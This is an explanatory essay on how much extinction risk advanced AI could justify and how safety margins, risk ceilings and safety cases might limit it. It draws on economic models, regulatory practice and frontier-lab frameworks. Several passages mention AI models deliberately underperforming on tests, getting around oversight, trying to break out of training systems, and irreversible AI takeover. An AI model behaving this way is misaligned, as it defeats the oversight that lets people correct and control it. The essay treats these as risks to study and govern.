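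Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied much more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare regions to see how electricity use and deaths changed with prices, allowing for the weather. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died during very cold weather. The economists estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. By comparison, about 1,232 people had died from the evacuation around the plant.

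If those cities were typical, the national figure would be about 4,600. The benefit of closing the other reactors was a lower chance of another accident, and nobody can observe that reduction. Counting deaths alone, the closures would have been worthwhile only if they prevented almost four accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years. This seems very unlikely, though a full comparison would also include the land contamination avoided by preventing accidents and the effects of the extra air pollution caused by the closures.

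Drug regulators risk the two errors described earlier every time they judge a trial. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects for nothing, or reject one that does. In the usual design, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on the harm each of 25 deadly diseases does to calculate what that chance should be to minimise expected harm for each disease.

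For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1% and 2%, so the standard threshold was slightly too lenient.

Such a loose threshold can make sense. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a trial with the 2.5% threshold misses 20% of the drugs that work. If the regulator raises the threshold to 25% without changing the size of the trial, the trial will miss only about 1.7% of them. The looser threshold is then better if rejecting a good drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one. The harm ratio is probably far higher than that for patients who will otherwise die within months.

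Neither case involves an irrecoverable loss for society, though death is irrecoverable for the person who dies. Japan has since restarted some reactors, and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug and use what it learned to judge the next one. The harm from each mistake is limited, so researchers can compare both errors on the same scale. If approving one bad drug could kill everyone, researchers couldn't use past trials to determine where the threshold should be.

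### How much risk growth can justify

Nobody has comparable records for advanced AI, so economists have used models to estimate how much risk its benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a society that can use AI to make its economy grow much faster, but faces a small chance of extinction each year it does so. Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year while people use the AI, and the chance of extinction is 1% a year. People can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

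If they stop after *T* years, they have survived with probability *e*^(−0.01*T*), and their consumption is *e*^(0.1*T*) times its starting level. They should stop when the gain from another year of growth no longer makes up for the risk. This happens when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is ten. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption at present, so it makes sense to start using the AI.

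The best time to stop depends on *γ*, the previous section's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same value. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and the total value of consumption stays below a fixed limit however rich people become.

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, relative to the start | Total chance of extinction |
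|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

A society that always values another doubling would accept a one in three chance of extinction, while one with a *γ* of 2 would stop within five years. The two societies could agree about how dangerous AI is and still decide very differently. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth.

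Spending money to make AI safer might avoid having to give up its benefits. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, as American policy analysts commonly assume, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States, or more than 5% of output a year if spread over 20 years.

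How much a society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. With output of $86,000 per person, spending 1% of it for ten years costs each person about $8,600. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, which would justify the spending, but half that reduction would not. Jones ran simulations with a range of assumptions and concluded that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified even if people place no value on future generations.

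### Bostrom's case for accepting more risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and argues that they might rationally accept a much larger risk, because superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. He compares their choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who, by refusing a risky operation, avoids dying in surgery but will probably die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shares human aims could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

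The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would permanently reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it when

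(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, because medicine still couldn't stop ageing, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

This explains much of the difference from Jones's first results, in which AI makes people richer without extending their lives. Someone with plenty of money may have little use for more, but would still gain a lot from another century of healthy life. Bostrom notes that when Jones also allows AI to reduce death rates, the total risk worth accepting becomes much larger.

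### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after making it safer. In Bostrom's model of this choice, waiting reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, but about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. Expected years of life are highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

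(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

If the risk is already below this level, they should launch at once. Suppose it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so that *k* is about 0.105. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by five percentage points, which easily outweighs the deaths during that year. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would reduce it by less than two points. Waiting longer would then lose slightly more expected life than it saves.

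| Yearly reduction in the launch risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. People gain too little by waiting if progress is very slow, and if it is very fast, they soon remove most of the risk and have little reason to wait longer. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate or the initial risk is extremely high.

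These results depend heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. If the initial risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 14 years. The best delay rises to 76 years for people who value each future year 3% less than the year before. For these people, it falls to 27 years if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now.

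Bostrom bases his practical suggestion on a version of his model in which safety improves at different speeds over time. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have such a system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a short burst of rapid progress, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year for five years.

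If the risk in this scenario starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The strategy is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, if the capability would otherwise be ten years away, the best choice is to develop it as soon as possible so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

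We can learn little from the exact length of the pause, because it ends just when Bostrom assumes that rapid progress will end. If researchers could keep reducing the risk by 25% a year for three years, a longer pause would be better. Even after the 1.3-year pause reduced the risk, a planner following this advice would still be accepting about a 26% chance that everyone dies.

Being able to wait for test results before deciding when to launch can make the best pause longer or shorter. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, allowing for tests raises the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, good results let people launch sooner, so the average delay falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises slightly. People do better on average in both scenarios, provided they act on the results.

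Bostrom also thinks real pauses could go wrong. If people pause too early and decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Safety rules could create paperwork that takes researchers away from useful work. If chips keep improving during a pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

### Who takes the risk, and who is left out

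In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligence with the right aims would probably make radical life extension possible, but he objects to calculating what people should want without asking them. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. People could not opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

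People would also have good reasons to disagree about when to launch. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the formula above, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because many of them are old, ill or poor. But averaging over everyone doesn't justify making a healthy child accept the risk that suits a dying adult.

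The other major objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years at its present size. This adds 10,000 years of future life for each person alive today. If a planner counts those years equally, the condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000

and the limit on *x* falls from 97% to about 12%. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, the limit is about 0.14%. The limit would be higher if superintelligence also protected humanity from other disasters or allowed far more people to live. Even so, the 97% figure depends heavily on leaving out the loss that makes extinction different from the deaths of everyone now alive.

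In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on very small chances of immortality. Existing people care about what happens after they die. Many want their grandchildren to have children, and would consider human extinction terrible even if everyone alive today first had a long and happy life. Bostrom replied that he doesn't base his whole view of ethics on the interests of existing people, but thinks they should form part of a more complete one. He also said that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

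The limit also depends on the assumed life extension, but it stays high even if a planner strongly doubts that assumption. If there is only a one in five chance that a successful superintelligence brings 1,400 years of life, and otherwise people live for 40 years, the limit is still 87%. Valuing each future year 3% less than the year before has a bigger effect, lowering the limit to 44%. The result would also change if medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that people would then have good reason to wait much longer, since fewer would die during the delay.

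Another commenter pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A few powerful people might control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's simple condition compares only years of life, so it leaves out the possibility of a future that people would consider worse than dying.

The condition also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain deaths of 97% of people, because it counts only average years. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But that plan would at least leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave no one.

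Bostrom has responded that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The paper's later models account for some of what the first one leaves out, and Bostrom says they don't support any particular policy on their own either. He describes what he proved fairly, though the paper has a table of these limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". Häggström worries that policymakers will remember the conclusion without the conditions it depends on.

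### A much lower limit

Other economists have reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth. In their main example, AI takes over the economy's important decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year. They find, as Jones does, that the answer depends mostly on *γ*.

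| *γ* | Largest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting | If extinction is certain, the soonest acceptable date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | After 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

They consider a *γ* of 1.5 realistic, so their main limit is 0.28%, compared with Bostrom's 97%. When *γ* is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling, so people already close to it gain little from even enormous growth.

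In this model, the figure of 0.28% also depends on how far today's consumption exceeds the minimum needed to survive. The published limits imply that it is about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. At that ratio, people already have more than 99% of the greatest possible value of consumption, so they should risk almost nothing for more. If the minimum were $1,000 a year and everything else stayed the same, the largest acceptable risk would be about 9%, which is still far below 97% but about thirty times the published figure.

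Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much a planner would give up to remove the risk completely. With a *γ* of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

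In this example the economy is growing by 30% a year, so if people gave up 87.5% of what it produces, they would reach each level of consumption about seven years later. The first few years would be extremely hard, since people would start with an eighth of what they have now. After that, it would be much like becoming rich seven years later. Accepting this to remove a 10% chance of extinction is more believable than the 87.5% figure suggests.

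Growiec and Prettner accept that AI could also reduce deaths from other causes, which would strengthen the case for building it. Their main results exclude this effect, just as Bostrom's exclude future generations. Someone who believes that AI will bring centuries of healthy life, and who cares mainly about people alive today, should accept far more risk than someone who expects it mainly to bring wealth. This disagreement is partly about what the benefits would be and whose lives count, so more accurate forecasts of the danger wouldn't settle it.

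### When several catastrophes threaten

All these models treat AI as the only danger that people might pay to avoid, but governments also have to prepare for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government can make a serious mistake by judging each danger separately, because averting all of them may be the wrong policy even if averting each one is worth more than it costs.

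In one model, catastrophes happen at random and reduce consumption, and a society can remove each threat by permanently giving up a fixed share of its consumption. Suppose there are six similar threats. Averting any one of them while the others remain is worth 30% of consumption but costs only 20%, so averting each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The costs add up quickly, because a society that pays for *n* projects keeps only 0.8^*n* of its consumption. The benefits grow more slowly. If *γ* is 2, averting *n* threats is worth as much as multiplying consumption by 1 + 0.43*n*, before paying for the projects. The overall effect is equivalent to multiplying consumption by 0.8^*n* × (1 + 0.43*n*).

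| Threats averted | Overall effect, as a permanent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | +14% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | +17% |
| 4 | +11% |
| 5 | +3% |
| 6 | −6% |

The society should avert two of the threats and live with the other four. Averting all six would leave people worse off than doing nothing. Each project makes people poorer now, so paying for the next one hurts more. Each project also makes them better off in the future, so they gain less by removing another threat. A ministry that looked at only one threat would miss both effects and could recommend its project in good faith.

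This is a good reason to compare precautions against AI with precautions against other dangers before paying for all of them. But when the dangers could cause extinction, taking one precaution can make the others more valuable. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1% from AI, 1% from pandemics and 1% from all other dangers combined. Humanity could then expect to survive for about 33 years. Removing the risk from AI would raise this to 50 years, and removing the risk from pandemics as well would raise it to 100. The second precaution adds three times as many years as the first because people are more likely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

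AI can also reduce the other dangers. If those dangers created a 10% yearly chance of extinction, and AI would halve it while adding 1% of its own, humanity could expect to survive for about 17 years with AI and only ten without it. Halting AI would then be the more dangerous choice. But Growiec and Prettner think the other dangers are much smaller than the risk from AI. They suggest that humanity could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as long with nuclear and biological weapons included. If the other dangers created a yearly risk of only 0.01%, humanity could expect to survive for 10,000 years without AI. An AI that removed all of those dangers but added a lasting 1% yearly risk would cut this to 100 years.

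## How large a safety margin should be

A planner who has decided how much risk is worth taking still needs a limit that other people can check. Regulators in older industries set such limits by requiring a design to survive a particular accident, however unlikely, or by setting the highest probability of disaster they will accept.

### Aircraft, reactors and submarines

An airliner's manufacturer has to show that the plane can climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely engines fail. Nuclear regulators make similar demands for a fixed list of severe accidents. For a sudden leak in a reactor's cooling system, the operator has to show that emergency cooling can still protect the core even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Touzet and colleagues describe such pessimistic assumptions as a kind of safety margin,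 because a plant that can survive the assumed accident should also cope with milder ones. The operator may have to meet a numerical limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature, but nobody has to estimate how likely the accident is.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also limits the probability of failure, allowing at most a one in a billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

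Regulators can compare a limit like this with experience because so many aircraft are flying. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year, a type of failure that occurs exactly at the limit will happen about once in ten years. If the true rate is a hundred times the limit, it will happen about ten times a year, and investigators will soon notice.

Reactors are fewer, so their record is less informative. Suppose a regulator accepts one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. Fifty reactors running for 40 years without core damage would rule out only rates above about 15 times that limit.

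Regulators came to use probabilities partly because of accidents. Engineers made the first systematic calculation of reactor risk in the United States in 1975. Four years later, a chain of equipment failures and human errors damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island. Such chains had been hard to predict with the older method of checking listed accidents. Aviation authorities began moving towards probabilities in the late 1990s because meeting design standards hadn't prevented accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interacted badly. Both industries also kept their older requirements.

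The US Navy is stricter about what counts as evidence. Its SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, requires builders to supply facts from observations, measurements or tests. The Navy keeps design, materials and construction separate enough to check each independently. It doesn't certify a boat based on calculated probabilities, because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities mainly for new technology with no record of observations, measurements or tests, such as lithium-ion batteries.

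By the Navy's standard, nobody could certify a frontier model against loss of control. Touzet and colleagues argue that fixed guarantees are hard to obtain for AI because people can't list every serious accident a general-purpose model might cause, the model may find a way around a rule that looked safe, and nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as losing control.

### Buffers before a dangerous capability

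AI companies usually set a limit on a model's capabilities, above which it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies. These companies typically test models during training, before release and afterwards.

The size of the buffer should depend on what could go wrong between a test and the developer acting on it. In the earlier example, the developer expects a model to become dangerous at a score of 60. Suppose the testers may have missed up to 5 points of ability, training may add 10 points before the next test, and outsiders may add another 10 by giving the model better tools. If all three could happen together, the developer has to act at 35. A limit of 40 would cover any two but not all three. Testing twice as often would halve the growth between tests to 5 points, and 40 would then be low enough.

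Companies have more often added a safety margin by acting before they are sure. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security safeguards to work on Astra because it had decided the models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. It kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2024, when it sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical model. In the scenario, the developers couldn't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or deliberately underperform on tests, so they needed a safety argument even though it might have had neither ability.

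This kind of buffer grows when tests become less informative, as it should, but it has no fixed size. A developer that is too confident in its tests will rule out a danger too early. With a score-based margin, it would at least have to stop at a number it had written down beforehand.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code doesn't give a number for the margin, so each company has to choose one and justify it.

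### Who has to make the case

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, and therefore how large the safety margin is. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

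OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to European and Californian rules, covers models OpenAI has released. It covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for OpenAI and other developers. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. Ideally it would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Because the rule applies to continuing a run,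 a developer could start one before completing the documents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems it uses for training. The safety cases and reviews shift the burden of proof, because work stops unless someone makes the case for continuing. But the people who make that case and those who accept it still mostly work for the same company.

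thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the September proposal would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out fully, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

| Rule | Who provides evidence | Who judges it | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure at take-off | Manufacturer | Aviation regulator | The aircraft can still climb safely |
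| SUBSAFE | Designers and builders | US Navy | Verified facts meet fixed requirements |
| OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| One framework that Touzet and colleagues describe | Developer, with independent auditors | Regulator | Estimated harm is below a set limit |

A safety case covers deploying a system "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A case for a question-answering assistant wouldn't justify giving the same model control of a company's computers.

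Even a well-made safety case can justify less confidence than it appears to. If a case depends on ten independent claims and people are 95% confident in each, they should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true. To be 99% confident in all ten, they would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Developers also sometimes replace a claim they can't test with a similar one they can, and the difference may hide the danger. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer cited by Touzet and colleagues, fears that people who set out to prove a system safe will overlook evidence against them, and recommends that they try to show it is unsafe.

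### One per cent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI:

- Companies would temporarily stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- They would have to use at least, say, 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.
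- They could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- They would have to keep their estimated existential risk below a ceiling, such as 1% per company per month.

The forecasters would start with the simpler measures, but they think a risk ceiling would be best if governments could run it well. A fixed share of computing power mostly adds time while models are still fairly weak, but the forecasters care most about slowing down near the end, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety work. A ceiling would also give a company a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving, or to use a safer but less efficient design.

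Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The company would therefore have to persuade these assessors that its risk is low. It might, for instance, show them what it would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected.

The 1% figure comes from a worked example covering the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. The forecasters suppose that this "takeoff" lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They also suppose that the ceiling could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% chance averages roughly 1% per company per month.

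If a company has a constant 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, its chance of causing one within 30 months is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). With three such companies and independent risks, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in that time is about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

Over 18 months, three companies reach about 42%, close to the 40% in the example. But the ceiling is meant to slow development down, and if the takeoff lasts 30 months instead, the average has to fall to about 0.57% per company per month to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit is therefore of little use without a limit on the number of months or on the total.

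The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling of 1% a month is enormous by the standards of aviation. Spread evenly over the month, it is about 14,000 times the FAA's hourly limit, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash. The forecasters chose the figure by asking how low the risk could go if the United States acted alone, not how much risk people should accept. Under the economic model that put the largest acceptable extinction risk at 0.28%, one company at the ceiling would reach that limit in about nine days.

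The forecasters also list ways the ceiling could go wrong. Companies would pressure assessors, and a government could use the assessors' judgement to punish a company it disliked. A company might also do whatever reduced next month's estimate and neglect research that would take years to produce results.

### Working out whether a ceiling is possible

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. His model's deadline lets each stage of AI development arrive at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A takeoff that would otherwise take 18 months could therefore last at most 30.

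Gan sets the hazard ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would leave a chance of *e*^(−2.82), or about 6%, of getting through a month without a catastrophe.

The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings (2^5.8 ≈ 57).

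In Gan's main scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research can halve the hazard every 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling then takes at least 17.2 months, which fits into 30. More generally, if *h* is the final hazard, *c* the ceiling and *r* the fastest monthly rate at which safety research can reduce the logarithm of the hazard, the minimum time is

ln(*h*/*c*) / *r* = 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

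If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, *r* is half as large and the minimum time is 34 months. No plan can then meet both the ceiling and the deadline, and the same is true whenever productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the assumed level.

A regulator therefore can't promise both a ceiling on danger and a deadline without knowing the minimum productivity of safety research. If it promised only the ceiling, it could wait as long as necessary, and if it promised only the deadline, it could accept whatever danger remained. To meet both, the company must gain enough safety knowledge before the deadline. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing, it can't rule out that this will take longer than any deadline it sets.

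Even 57% may not be enough, since this calculation leaves no computing power for building the new models and omits the danger of training them. Gan distinguishes the hazard of operating a model, which grows with time, from the hazard of each advance to a stronger one. In his scenario the two are equal when a company develops at full speed, so such a company needs one more halving at the end.

Gan therefore devises a plan that includes both. The company spends its first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develops AI along the original path, a year late. Because its total computing power doubles every six months, this development takes 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Gan hasn't shown whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of that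 level.

The plan also depends on the company learning from a fairly weak model how to protect much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would need more productive safety research than Gan assumes.

### What the promises cost

At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months, but they would lose only 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, because services at the end of that period are worth far more than those at the beginning.

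Better evidence about productivity would reduce this loss. If a regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers would spend 7.5 months on safety before resuming development. Customers would then get 38.9% of computing power during development and lose 4.1% of five-year value, though they would still lose about half of the value in the first two years. This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. With the same productivity, the plan with the larger loss would reduce that chance to 2%, so customers lose less partly because the safety margin is smaller.

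The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than Gan's plans achieve. If the combined hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − *e*^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plans do better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and approaches it only at the end. A regulator that wanted to guarantee a low total risk over the period would have to limit that total directly.

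All of these figures depend on judgements. The 75%, the 40% and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's examples. Gan chose the productivity that would make a 12-month pause reduce the 75% to 40%, so his "fitted" productivity comes from a guess about the pause's effect, not from observation. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. He mentions forecasters who put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

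A lower starting risk doesn't change his productivity requirements, because he lowers the ceiling by the same proportion. If the ceiling were fixed, a lower starting risk would make a big difference. With a full-speed risk of 10%, the final hazard would be only about 4.4 times the present ceiling, and the minimum time would fall to about six months. Someone who rejects the 75% can still use the formula with different numbers.

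### Fixing the inputs instead

The other proposals from August set how companies use their computing power or which models they use. A regulator would know how much these rules delay development, but the remaining risk would depend on how well safety research works.

If safety research achieved nothing, some of these rules would raise the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. Minimum shares for customers and safety would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. Allowing only older models to do AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that slows development most when models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because companies would have more computing power afterwards and get through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan notes that this last result could reverse if moving faster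 made each advance more dangerous.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion study, looks for the fixed shares of compute that a regulator would regret least across 13 possibilities for how safety research works. For example, the research may be more or less productive, or lessons from weak models may fade. The regulator applies minimax regret to the chance of catastrophe, while limiting customers' losses to about two months' worth of services.

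In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the largest regret is 0.15 percentage points. The best use of a limited budget is nearly the same whether safety research works well or badly, so the regulator loses little by committing early.

If safety research also speeds up capabilities and customers can immediately use the computing power freed after the takeoff, the largest regret rises to 5.9 points. It rises because development then takes less time and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could have called for more safety research. In this exercise, finding out whether safety research has this side effect is worth more than finding out how productive the research is.

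A rule with small regret can still lead to a terrible outcome. If the danger continues after the takeoff, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and its regret is small because every other rule within the regulator's budget is almost as bad. Gan warns that robustness in this sense "does not mean low risk". When failure would be irrecoverable, a planner who sees such a result should question the budget or the decision to build the system, since choosing the best available shares would barely help.

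When companies spend on safety also matters. Under Gan's assumed productivity, a constant safety share reduces the risk from 75% to about 58%. Spending the same total but more of it early reduces the risk to 51%, because what researchers learn early protects all the later models.

### Whether anyone can measure the hazard

Gan describes his treatment of enforcement and hazard measurement as "idealized". Regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and tell training from serving customers, but they find it harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. Even companies don't always know how much of their own research falls into each category. Gan reports that Anthropic used best-effort labels from one week to estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety.

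Measuring the hazard is much harder than measuring the computing power. By the 3/*n* rule, three companies would have to operate for about eight years without a catastrophe to show that the rate was below 1% per company per month, and the takeoff might last only two years. The ceiling proposed by the AI Futures Project would require quantitative risk estimates, and the project notes that METR's existing risk report on frontier companies contains none.

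Experts can estimate some parts of the risk. In a study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated the chance that attackers with such a model would succeed at one step of an attack. Such estimates are useful because they draw on specialists' experience of many attacks, and experts have no comparable experience of AI takeover.

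Assessors would therefore probably disagree, and the choice of assessors could decide whether a company passed. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their average is 3.7%, well above the ceiling. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with one who agreed with the most relaxed, the average would fall to 0.4%, and the company could continue without changing anything.

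They would also have to agree on what they were estimating. The AI Futures Project suggests that an irreversible takeover might begin when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre. Most people would count the deaths of over a billion people as proof of a takeover, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before that. Defining takeover by an earlier event is more useful for prevention, but it also gives a higher estimate of the risk for the same company, so a regulator has to choose the ceiling and the definition together.

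The company can allow for errors in the estimates by setting its working limit below the ceiling. If assessors might be underestimating the hazard fivefold, the company would have to keep its estimated risk at a fifth of the ceiling. Gan's formula then gives the time this margin requires.

| Possible underestimate of the hazard | Minimum time at the assumed productivity | Minimum time at 69% of it |
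|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 25 months |
| 2 times | 20 months | 29 months |
| 5 times | 24 months | 35 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 39 months |

These times assume that all computing power goes to safety research, so they are the shortest possible. At 69% productivity, a company could barely allow for a twofold error within the 30 months, but the three assessors in the example differed by a factor of 100. A larger margin would require more productive safety research or a later deadline, and how quickly rivals would catch up limits how late the deadline can be.

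## Precaution when rivals do not stop

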